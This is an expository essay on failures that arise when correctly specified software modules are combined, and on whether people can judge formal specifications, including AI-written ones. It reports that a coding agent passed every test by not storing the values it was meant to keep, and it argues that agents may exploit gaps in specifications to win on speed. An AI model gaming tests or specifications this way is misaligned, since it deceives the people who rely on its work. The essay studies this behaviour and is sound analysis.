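These four failures became well known because they were expensive or disruptive, so they don't show how often contracts prevent failures. If a precondition had stopped Ariane 5's software from passing review, there would have been no inquiry and no argument in a magazine. The four failures also don't show how common interface faults are, and even the systematic studies report different rates.

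Writing the right clause is also much easier after an accident. The Ariane engineers had examined every operation that could cause this kind of error, but reviewers in a programme of that size deal with thousands of potential problems, while the Inquiry Board could concentrate on one. The engineers also left two other variables unprotected, and these caused no trouble on that flight, so even among three known risks the need for a particular clause was not obvious beforehand.

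Investigators also choose which cause to emphasise. NASA defines a root cause as the first action, or failure to act, that a policy or procedure could have systematically controlled. A broken interface specification fits that definition well, but the same report lists eight contributing causes, including a navigation team that was too small and knew too little about the spacecraft. The navigators began using the faulty files in April 1999 and saw within about a week that something was wrong, but they didn't find the cause before the spacecraft reached Mars. Better communication could have saved the mission without any change to the software or its contracts.

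Each of these failures involves a quantity that fits in one line of a contract: a range, a unit, a number of fields or a maximum size. This makes them unusually favourable examples for contracts, and they don't include failures that occur even when every module satisfies its contract.

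## Which failures pass every module's check?

An online shop can lose orders or leak card numbers even when its order service, payment service and database all meet their contracts. The assume-guarantee rule rules out such interaction failures only if someone has written a requirement for the whole system and shown that the contracts imply it. This is hard when the requirement concerns something no single module controls, such as the total load on the database or the order of events on different machines.

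### One order, 64 attempts

Most modules that call another over a network try again when a call fails. This works well if failures are rare and independent. If one call in 100 fails at random, four attempts in a row fail only once in 100 million.

Now suppose the shop's database is overloaded and rejects everything. The client, the order service and the payment service each make up to four attempts, so one click on "buy" leads to this:

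1. The payment service queries the database four times, then reports an error to the order service.
2. The order service calls the payment service three more times, which brings the total to 16 queries.
3. The client receives an error and sends the order three more times, which brings the total to 64.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, describes three layers of software above a database. If each layer makes up to four attempts for every request it receives, one request at the top can become 64 database queries. Every module has kept its contract, which allows four attempts per request, but no contract limits the total. The extra queries also arrive when the database is least able to handle them.

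### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can also keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for such metastable failures. A trigger such as a brief surge in traffic pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour then keeps it there.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client software resends each request every four steps until it gets an answer. If a surge leaves a queue of about 140 requests, new requests have to wait four steps, so the clients start to send everything at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step but can still process only 35, so the queue grows, the waits get longer, and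 the clients send more copies. Much of the server's work goes into answering copies of requests it has already answered. The simulated system recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though the clients' own demand had returned to normal.

Each module behaves correctly on its own. The server answers each request it reaches, and the client software resends any request that gets no answer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such faults "sins of composition" because each module's attempt to recover interferes with the other.

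Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied, and the longest failure lasted over three days. In more than half of the failures, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. The researchers often had to guess the mechanism from a sparse report. Their survey also can't show how common these failures are, for the same reason that Tang and colleagues' count of cloud incidents can't.

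Often there is no bug to find. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 per second. This is a sensible way to save money, but if the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000.

### Putting load into a contract

Google recommends a retry budget, such as a limit of 60 retries per minute for each process. Suppose each of the shop's three layers may send at most 1.1 calls for every call it receives. These limits multiply, so the database receives at most 1.1³, or 1.33, times its normal load. That is far less than 64 times, but the simulated server could handle only 1.17 times its normal load. A limit of 1.05 per layer would be low enough, because 1.05³ is 1.16. A reviewer who studied only one module couldn't tell which limit was safe, because that depends on the number of layers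 and the database's spare capacity.

A budget also makes some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. In the simulated case, a repair with a smaller downside is to have the server process original requests before copies. Making clients wait longer after each failed attempt also works, but it adds delay.

Capacity is harder to specify than a number of retries because it changes with the hardware and the traffic. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulation to predict when a service is vulnerable. These predictions come from a model, so they are only as accurate as its figures for load and speed.

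Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. Farahbakhsh and colleagues partly address it by proving that a system recovers from every shock of a stated kind. Such a proof covers every fault those shocks could trigger, including faults nobody has identified. They did this for a redesigned cluster manager, the software that keeps the right number of servers running, after an incident at a large gaming platform. Someone still has to specify the kind of shock and require the system to recover from it, but no longer has to foresee how the system would fail.

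### Modules that wait for each other

Suppose the shop's customers can send each other store credit. A transfer locks the sender's account and then the recipient's, moves the credit, and releases both locks. If Alice and Bob send each other credit at the same moment, one transfer may lock Alice's account while the other locks Bob's. Each transfer then waits forever for the lock the other holds, which is a deadlock. Both transfers can still be proved partially correct, because neither finishes with a wrong result.

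The usual fix is to number the locks and require every module to take them in increasing order. In a deadlock, modules form a circle in which each waits for a lock that the next one holds. Under the rule, that lock has a higher number than any lock the waiting module already holds. A deadlock would therefore require the numbers to rise all the way around the circle and return to where they started, which is impossible.

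A checker can apply this rule to one module at a time, but each operation's contract then has to list the locks it may take, including those taken by the operations it calls. Parnas wanted interfaces to hide that kind of detail. If an AI system adds a lock to an internal operation of the payment service, the contracts of all the operations that call it, directly or indirectly, may change.

Some deadlocks involve no locks. Google describes services that each have a fixed pool of threads, which are workers that handle one request at a time. If all of service A's threads are busy, a thread in service B that calls A has to wait. If A's threads are also waiting for B, both pools can fill up and stop. Google advises letting requests go only down through the layers of a system, never between services on the same level, which is the lock-ordering rule applied to services.

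Almost every program should be free of deadlock, so a checker can look for it by default, and overseers don't have to foresee the particular problem with Alice and Bob. But the checker will miss the second kind of deadlock unless its model of the system includes the limited number of threads.

### Amazon's outdated plan

A race is a fault whose effects depend on the timing of events, like the one that charged Alice only once for two simultaneous orders. On 19 October 2025, a race disabled the DynamoDB database service in AWS's northern Virginia region and many services that relied on it.

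AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner produces plans that assign servers to each name. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. With made-up plan numbers, the sequence was as follows:

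1. The first Enactor checked that plan 10 was newer than the plan in force and began applying it to one name after another. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner kept producing new plans. The second Enactor quickly applied plan 50 to every name, then began a clean-up to delete much older plans.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced plan 50 with plan 10. Its check was out of date by then.
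4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted plan 10, which removed every address for that name.

The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Whether every module met its contract depends on the contract's wording. Both Enactors complied if it required an Enactor to check once that its plan was newer. If it prohibited an Enactor from ever replacing a newer plan with an older one, the first Enactor broke it, although a test of one Enactor running alone would probably have passed.

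The obvious repair is to compare the plans and replace one with the other in a single indivisible step. This takes little work, but somebody has to think of it. A prover could have helped even if nobody had foreseen the race, as long as the top-level specification required DynamoDB's name always to have at least one address and the model let the Enactors run at different speeds. The proof would then have failed at the clean-up step.

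AWS restored the DNS entries after about two and a half hours, but the race also led to an overload in EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2's manager holds a lease on each physical server and has to check in with the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the manager had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established recovery procedure for it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which restored the leases three hours after the DNS repair. EC2 did not recover fully until 14 hours after the outage began.

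### Two views of one balance

The designers of Monad, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain), foresaw a similar danger. A 2026 account by Category Labs, which develops and verifies software for Monad, describes two parts of the system: consensus, which selects the transactions to include in the ledger, and execution, which carries them out. To save time, consensus runs without waiting for execution, so it checks whether a sender can pay the transaction fee using balances from three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier.

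Suppose Alice could afford the fee three blocks ago but has since spent the money. Consensus correctly applies its rule to that old balance and accepts the transaction. Execution then abandons the block because Alice can't pay, and this halts the chain. Category Labs reports that a violation of a similar property halted another blockchain, Sui, in May 2026.

Monad's remedy is to reserve up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. Execution cancels most transactions that would spend the reserve, so consensus can assume it is there. The property that connects the two parts is that the sender of any transaction consensus accepts can pay the fee when execution reaches it. Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving this for a model of the design and found a mistake in the draft, which protected only the sender's reserve. Bob could send a transaction that ran code on Alice's account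 and emptied it, leaving Alice unable to pay the fee for her next transaction.

A later bug got past this proof because the proof covered the model and not the code. Execution runs transactions in parallel on provisional balances and rechecks its assumptions afterwards. To avoid needless repetition, programmers changed it to recheck only that a balance was high enough, unless the code had registered that it needed the exact figure. Others were writing the reserve check at the same time and didn't know that it now had to register its need for the exact balance. With unlucky timing, a transaction that couldn't pay its fee got through and crashed a computer on the test network. Category Labs has since proved that the function matches the model, and thinks doing so earlier would have caught the bug.

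The proved property also allowed behaviour that users disliked. Execution cancelled some transactions unnecessarily, and an untrusted account could make any caller's whole transaction fail. Category Labs acknowledges that suitable properties would have exposed both problems, but nobody had stated those properties.

### Requirements that contradict each other

Everyone would agree that the system failed in the cases so far. They might not agree when two features each work as specified but their users want incompatible things. Telephone engineers have long dealt with this problem, which they call feature interaction.

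Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gives an example with two common features. Bob forwards all calls to Carol, and Carol blocks all calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for this part of the call. The blocking feature sees Bob's number and lets Carol's phone ring. Both features did what their specifications required, but the users wanted this:

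- Every call to Bob rings Carol's phone.
- No call from Alice rings Carol's phone.

A telephone system can satisfy either requirement alone, but not both when Alice calls Bob. A prover could find this contradiction if "from Alice" meant that Alice placed the call. But in the blocking feature's contract, "from Alice" means that the call carries Alice's number. Under that definition the two requirements are compatible, and Carol's phone still rings.

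Such interactions are common. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight ordinary telephone features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had documented interactions, 37 in all. Not all of these were faults, because the industry had specified how the features should behave together, but somebody had to write each of those rules. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of features, so a system with 100 features has 4,950 pairs.

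In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) specified each feature separately, then used a program to combine the specifications and search every reachable state for interactions. On an industry benchmark, it found 11 of 23 interactions. Current tools would presumably find more, but a tool can't always identify which interactions are harmful. Zave describes a case where Alice forwards calls to Bob, and Bob forwards calls to Carol. With these same settings, calls for Alice should go on to Carol's phone if Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, but they should stop at Bob's phone if Bob is away and Alice is borrowing Bob's office.

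The usual repair is to give one feature priority or switch one off while the other is active, which weakens one of the contracts. Carol's might become "no call from Alice rings, unless somebody forwarded it". Zave writes that general principles for settling such conflicts are "few and far between" in telecommunications, so people have to decide case by case. The parties may not want a settlement. Lennox and Schulzrinne (2000), in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, describe callers who use forwarding to get around an administrator's ban on certain numbers.

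The shop would have the same problem if one rule required a receipt in every parcel and another said that the recipient of a gift must never see its price. Somebody has to notice the conflict and choose which rule takes priority before a contract can record that choice.

### A secret in two halves

Some feature interactions reveal private information. In another of Zave's examples, Bob uses an email service that hides his address from Alice, then turns on an automatic holiday reply. The reply goes directly to Alice from his real address.

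Modules can also leak a secret together when no single output reveals anything about it. Suppose the secret is one bit and the key is another bit, chosen by a fair coin toss. One module publishes the "exclusive or" of the two, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Another module publishes the key.

| Secret | Key | First module's output | Second module's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
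| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each module's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so each module satisfies the contract "my output reveals nothing about the secret". But the secret is 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ, so anyone who sees both can work out the secret.

A stricter contract, noninterference, catches this mistake by requiring that secret inputs have no effect on what public users can see. To check it, someone has to label the key as secret or public. If the key is labeled secret, the second module violates noninterference by publishing it. If the key is labeled public, the first module violates it, because anyone who knows the key can work out the secret from that module's output. However, strict noninterference also forbids ordinary encryption, whose output changes with the message, so designers have to make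 exceptions and justify them.

### McCullough's loop

Even noninterference may fail when modules that each satisfy it are connected. Daryl McCullough showed this in the 1980s for systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance or timing. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) analyses McCullough's example, which has two nearly identical modules.

Each module sends out one secret message for each one it receives. It can also receive a public "cancel" command. If no secret messages are waiting when the command arrives, the module may publicly report "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to. A public user can't rule out any secret activity by observing either module alone. The report may mean that no messages arrived or that the module has already handled them, and a missing report reveals nothing because the report is optional.

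When the modules are connected in a loop, each sends its secret messages to the other, and the first passes the cancel command to the second. A secret message that enters the loop circulates forever. If messages travel instantly, it is always inside one of the modules, including when the command passes between them, so at most one module can report "nothing to cancel". A public user who sees both modules report "nothing to cancel" therefore knows that no secret message has entered.

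McLean calculated that a malicious program on the secret side could use such a loop to send out about a sixth of a bit per symbol, even when each module alone leaks nothing. McLean also identified feedback as the cause, since this form of noninterference still holds if the first module feeds the second and nothing comes back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved a similar result and found a way to connect modules with feedback while preserving the property. The shop can't realistically avoid feedback, because its order service can't continue until the payment service replies.

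The problem also affects the version of noninterference that tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs can each satisfy it and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

### Properties of more than one run

The rule for combining contracts doesn't help here because it applies to properties of single runs, and secrecy depends on comparing several. For example, a run in which the shop displays 7 is harmless if the shop would have displayed 7 whatever the secret was.

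Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general definition. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of its runs is one of them. McCullough's form of noninterference, for example, requires this:

> For any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second.

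Connecting two modules in a loop removes some of their possible runs, because each module can now do only what fits the other's behaviour. This can't break an ordinary property, which each run satisfies or violates on its own. It can break a hyperproperty that requires a matching third run to exist for every two runs, because the third run may be among those removed.

Rewriting a module can remove possible runs too. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. An observer can't learn the secret for certain from the output, because either value is possible whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret adds no new behavior, so it meets the same functional contract, but it reveals the secret. If nobody reads the rewritten code, this serious leak could go unnoticed.

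One fix is to choose a definition of security that still holds when systems are combined. McCullough proposed one called restrictiveness, and *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes how combining systems that satisfy it produces a system that also satisfies it. McLean offers a simpler definition, separability, which requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public history. Separability still holds when systems feed back into each other, but it forbids public events from affecting secret ones, so a system couldn't copy its public activity into an audit file and send that file out over a secret channel.

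A contract can survive rewriting if it instead requires that runs with the same public inputs always produce the same public outputs. Two runs are enough to show a violation, and removing runs can never create one. Clarkson and Schneider show that checkers can verify properties of this kind with ordinary invariants, although they had no complete method for hyperproperties in general. The requirement also forbids harmless random variation in the module's public output.

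Researchers have also written contracts that cover secrecy. *Hypercontracts* (2021) derives the information flow of a combined system from the contracts of its components. But *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives an example in which one piece of code satisfies McCullough's form of noninterference and the next satisfies a stricter form, and the logic's basic rules still can't combine these two facts to prove that the whole satisfies McCullough's form. The proof requires additional rules or stronger results about each piece.

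All these contracts must also list what is secret and what outsiders can observe. If the list of observable things leaves out running time, a module can pass its check and still leak secrets through its timing, as in de Moura's encryption example.

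## Can people tell whether a specification says what they want?

If people read only specifications, a wrong specification can pass every check and still produce the wrong software. Suppose the shop has to list prices from lowest to highest, and the overseer approves this contract without looking at the body:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
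{
  return [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no price in the output be higher than a later one. The body ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts this because an empty list has no prices out of order and the contract doesn't require the output to contain the input prices.

The first repairs that come to mind leave gaps too. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3:

| Clause added to the contract | A wrong output it still allows |
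|---|---|
| None | An empty list |
| Output has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Same length, and the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| `multiset(b) == multiset(a)` | None |

A multiset records how many times each value occurs, so the last clause rules out every wrong answer for a list of numbers. If the list contained whole orders sorted by price, the shop might also want orders with equal prices to stay in the sequence in which customers placed them. The contract would need another clause for that.

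Proving the surrounding system correct exposes some of these mistakes. If another module looks up a price in the sorted list, its proof depends on the price being there. The weak contract doesn't guarantee that, so the proof fails. But no module calls the system's top-level operations, so only a person can notice that their contracts are too weak.

A specification can also be vacuous because its assumptions can never be met. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). One system translated it as a statement about natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement covers no cases and Lean accepts a proof of it. To catch this, someone checking the translation would have to notice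 one symbol, the ℕ that restricts x to natural numbers.

### What a verifier's approval covers

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval says about AI-written programs. They distinguish three "surfaces" at which verified code can fail:

- **Surface A:** whether the verifier accepts the program.
- **Surface B:** whether at least one postcondition refers to a rule defined in the program's separate specification.
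- **Surface C:** whether the specification captures what the user asked for.

They first reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it ten times with Claude Opus 4.7 on each of 1,447 short programming problems from three benchmarks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
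| Programs Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs that pass at Surface B | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The method's prompt explains much of this. It shows the model a Dafny method with no postcondition, followed by tests written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes `expect` statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. For most of these programs, verification therefore established that the code was well formed and would finish, but not that it computed the right answer. Most of the programs did compute it. On HumanEval, 92.6% passed the standard tests and 77.4% passed an extended set.

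The figures for Surface B make the problem look worse than it is, because the check only looks for names. Every version of the `Charge` contract would fail it, since the clauses do the arithmetic directly instead of naming a separately defined rule. The check would also pass a postcondition that refers to a rule defined as `true`. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. The stronger evidence is that about nine in ten of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so an overseer had nothing to read.

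Their second experiment used their own system, which rejects any component that fails at Surface B. On two sets of Rust programming problems, it produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.5%) and 229 (14.8%) failed tests the system had not been given. A weak specification could cause such a failure, but so could the translation into Rust or a faulty test, and the totals don't separate these causes.

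Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and also passed the tests, only 535 (41%) passed stricter checks, which included whether the precondition matched the intended one and whether the postcondition rejected known wrong answers. This result matters more for the proposal to leave AI-written code unread. The programs that failed these checks may still work correctly, but if an AI system later rewrites one and only the contract constrains the new version, there may be little to stop that version from being wrong.

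All of these results come from short exercises and one model, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones.

### Where experts' proofs went wrong

The best-known study of bugs in verified software covers larger systems, with specifications and proofs written by human experts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, of which three were in specifications, two were in verification tools, and 11 were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

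These results give mixed support to reading only specifications. Proof seems to have worked where it applied, and wrong specifications accounted for a minority of the remaining bugs. But most of the bugs at the boundary involved assumptions about code outside the proof, which people have to judge as part of the trusted base. The 16 bugs are also only those the researchers found, in specifications that experts had written for publication. The proportions could be quite different when an AI system writes the specification quickly.

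An AI asked to model a program can instead reproduce a published model of the protocol the program uses, a mistake experts probably wouldn't make. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the data store Etcd in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. Etcd uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its copies consistent, and Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models tested, such specifications scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

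### Requirements nobody writes down

Some specifications are wrong because they omit something too obvious to mention. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how their group asked a coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it achieved this by not storing the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one on request.

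The researchers identify two separate gaps. They admit that they hadn't thought to write down the requirement that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The test data also didn't resemble real data, which nobody can recalculate.

This case counts more heavily against tests than against specifications, though it is often presented as a warning about specifications in general. The simplest contract for the store would require a request to return the value most recently saved under that name. A proof of that contract would have to cover every possible value, and no program can return an arbitrary value that it never kept. Writing even a basic contract would have forced someone to state the obvious requirement. However, a store that lost everything in a power cut would still satisfy this contract, because it has no clause about crashes.

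Krentsel and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete list of requirements for a system in a changing world. People often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the rule behind it, and they learn what they want by using the software. A company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one. Requirements can also conflict. For example, encrypting every message may make the software too slow to meet a strict limit on response time.

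Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) offers a rough measure of how much an unstated rule matters. It concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely crash a program, so automatic tools tend to miss them. Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) reports that the researchers took 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in four widely used programs and had Anthropic's model Mythos 5 look for them in several ways, with three attempts per bug.

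| Method | Bugs found when told the broken rule | Bugs found when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an informal proof that the code is correct | 21 | 8 |
| Reading the code | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution (working out which inputs lead down each path) | 13 | Not reported |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) with checks written by the model | 1 | Not reported |

The model found nearly all the violations when it was given the rule, but at most about half of the bugs when it wasn't. This supports the proposed division of labour, in which people supply the rules and machines look for violations, but it also shows that the approach depends heavily on people supplying the right rules.

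AI systems are getting better at working out the rules themselves. Under the same conditions without hints, the older Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The sample is small, and the newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, so part of the improvement may not be real. But the same approach also found bugs that nobody had reported. It found more than a hundred errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs for safety before running them. One error, present since 2020, involved the rule that a certain pointer, or memory address, is never zero. The checker applied this rule to a comparison of only 32 bits of the pointer, which can all be zero even when the full address is not.

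Before approving a contract, an overseer could ask a model which rules the software should obey, then decide which to add. This could help because people find it easier to recognise a missing requirement than to think of it themselves.

### Ways to check a specification

The most direct way to check a specification is to try it on examples. It should accept the right output for a given input and reject wrong ones. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) automated this for Dafny contracts, most of them written by language models. For each problem, Lahiri's program took three tests and altered each expected output in up to five ways. It then used Dafny to test whether the contract accepted the correct outputs and to measure what share of the altered ones it rejected.

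One contract was for a method that finds the elements two lists have in common. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4 and 5. The contract required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but didn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so it also accepted 4 alone or 5 alone. This is the same mistake as in the sorting contract. The researchers who reviewed the common-elements contract by hand had given it their highest rating.

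Lahiri's program could process 64 of the 153 contracts in the collection. Its scores agreed with the human ratings in most cases, but it found that at least three contracts people had rated as strong were too weak. It also exposed errors in the tests, such as the cube of 5 copied as 25. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether people can judge a specification by reading it. They usually judged correctly, but they missed omissions that a few altered outputs revealed, even though the contracts were only a few lines long and the problems were easy to understand. These results don't show how well people would judge the contracts of a payment system.

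Another method keeps the specification unchanged and introduces a bug into the code. If the proof still succeeds, the contract does not forbid that bug. Suppose a tool replaces the condition `amount <= balance` in the body of `Charge` with `false`, so that every payment fails. Dafny accepts this version under the original three postconditions but rejects it once the contract includes `ok <==> amount <= balance`.

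The opposite result, a proof that breaks after a change, is less informative because the contract may have ruled out the bug or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. Lahiri describes earlier work by Endres and colleagues in which a language model wrote the damaged programs, and the share of them that a specification caught closely matched people's judgement of the specification's quality. But Endres and colleagues ran the specifications as checks during tests and did not use proofs.

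A person can also state something that ought to follow from the contract and ask the prover to confirm it. For the original contract of `Charge`, the shop's owner might expect that a payment succeeds whenever the balance covers it:

```
lemma PaysWhenAble(balance: int, amount: int, ok: bool, left: int)
  requires 0 < amount <= balance
  requires ok ==> left == balance - amount
  requires !ok ==> left == balance
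  requires 0 <= left
  ensures  ok
{ }
```

The first `requires` line describes a customer with enough money, and the other three repeat the contract's postconditions. Dafny can't prove the lemma because a refused payment also satisfies all four lines. The failed proof shows the owner what the contract is missing without referring to the code.

No one seems to have measured how many wrong specifications this method catches, and it depends on someone thinking of the right expectation. In Farchi's bank-transfer service, an expectation about who owned the account would have exposed the missing condition, but anyone who thought of that expectation could have put the condition in the contract to begin with.

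The remaining method is to have two people or systems write the specification separately, then use a prover to check whether the versions are equivalent. If only one version of the sorting contract has the multiset clause, the prover can produce an output that one version accepts and the other rejects, such as an empty list. The overseer then only has to decide whether an empty list is acceptable, which is much easier than judging either contract. Krentsel and colleagues mention research that compares AI translations of mathematical statements this way.

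Its weakness is that both versions may omit the same thing. Krentsel and colleagues likewise argue that adding more AI reviewers does not help much if they all work from the same incomplete description. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults. Two language models trained on much the same text are probably less independent than two engineers, and even engineers are not fully independent if they have read the same requirements document.

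When an older version of the program exists, it can serve as a restatement that includes many requirements nobody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running a formal model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This comparison would probably have exposed the model of Etcd that came from the Raft paper. It can't reveal a mistake that the model and the program share, and new software has no older version to compare against.

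### Are specifications easier to check than code?

The software researcher Alperen Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) he argues that the word "verified" hides the hard part. He writes that people don't need to review the proofs, since a machine checks them, but do have to review the definitions, the model of the software and the prover, which are hard to check.

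Keles would rather trust someone who reports a bug than someone who announces that a system has none, because of how each claim can be checked. A bug report from a failing test identifies at least one input that causes trouble, and anyone can confirm it by running that input. A proof covers all inputs, and a mistake in any definition may undermine it without producing a failing input that someone could run.

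Keles also thinks people used to trust proofs partly for social reasons. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, other experts reviewed it, and later projects built on it. Even those systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than experts can review in this way. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties have been proved and what assumptions the proof makes.

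Tolmach and Klaus cite figures that support the worry about volume. One AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, and 89.5% of them compiled, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to. Knowing that a statement compiles is not much help to a reader who can't tell whether it has the intended meaning.

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on a conversation with de Moura and appeared three days before Keles's essay, argues that specifications are worth the effort of checking them. Requirements documents tend to drift away from the code, whereas a machine can recheck code against a formal specification after every change. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the Lean version of zlib to make it faster, and each version had to keep the proof that decompression restores the original data. In one benchmark, the result took 4.57 seconds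 to compress a collection of files, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version. People had to understand one short theorem, which stayed the same as the code changed. Formal models can also generate tests or serve as a reference for new code.

This reply answers the objection about effort better than the one about difficulty. A compression library has an unusually short specification, whereas experts took years to specify the seL4 kernel. A specification may also be short because its author left things out, as with the two-line contract for sorting. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because an engine has a clear job but no formula describes a comfortable seat. The reply works for software like databases, but neither side has a specification for the parts that customers see.

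Keeping a specification stable also has a drawback when AI agents rewrite the code. A human programmer asked to "sort the prices" will write code that returns all of them, even if the specification doesn't require it. An agent that tries hundreds of versions in search of speed may find any omission that makes the program faster, and the longer a specification stays in use, the more time agents have to find one. If the agents that rewrote zlib had been judged only on speed and on whether their code satisfied the theorem, the fastest version they could have written would have compressed nothing, because the theorem doesn't require compression.

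## How much software can AI systems now prove correct from human-approved specifications?

The seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years to prove correct, is the usual measure of how much work verified software used to take. That is 435 lines per person-year, or about two per working day, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the ratio of proof to code as 23 to 1. Other projects went faster. *lf-lean*, an account by the verification company Theorem Labs of using AI to translate a textbook's theorems between two proof languages, gives a median of roughly 2,558 verified lines per person-year for landmark projects. Even at that rate, the million-line AT&T system that Perry and Stieg studied would have taken nearly 400 person-years to verify.

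In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published proofs far longer than seL4's, for software already in wide use. AI agents wrote the proofs, and a proof checker tested whether they were valid.

### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of `libsignal`, the protocol's reference implementation. The work had three stages:

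1. An agent guided by people wrote specifications in Lean of what the protocol must guarantee. According to Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, human experts reviewed every specification before the proof work began.
2. A team of other agents, working without human help, searched for proofs that the compiled program meets those specifications.
3. Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier.

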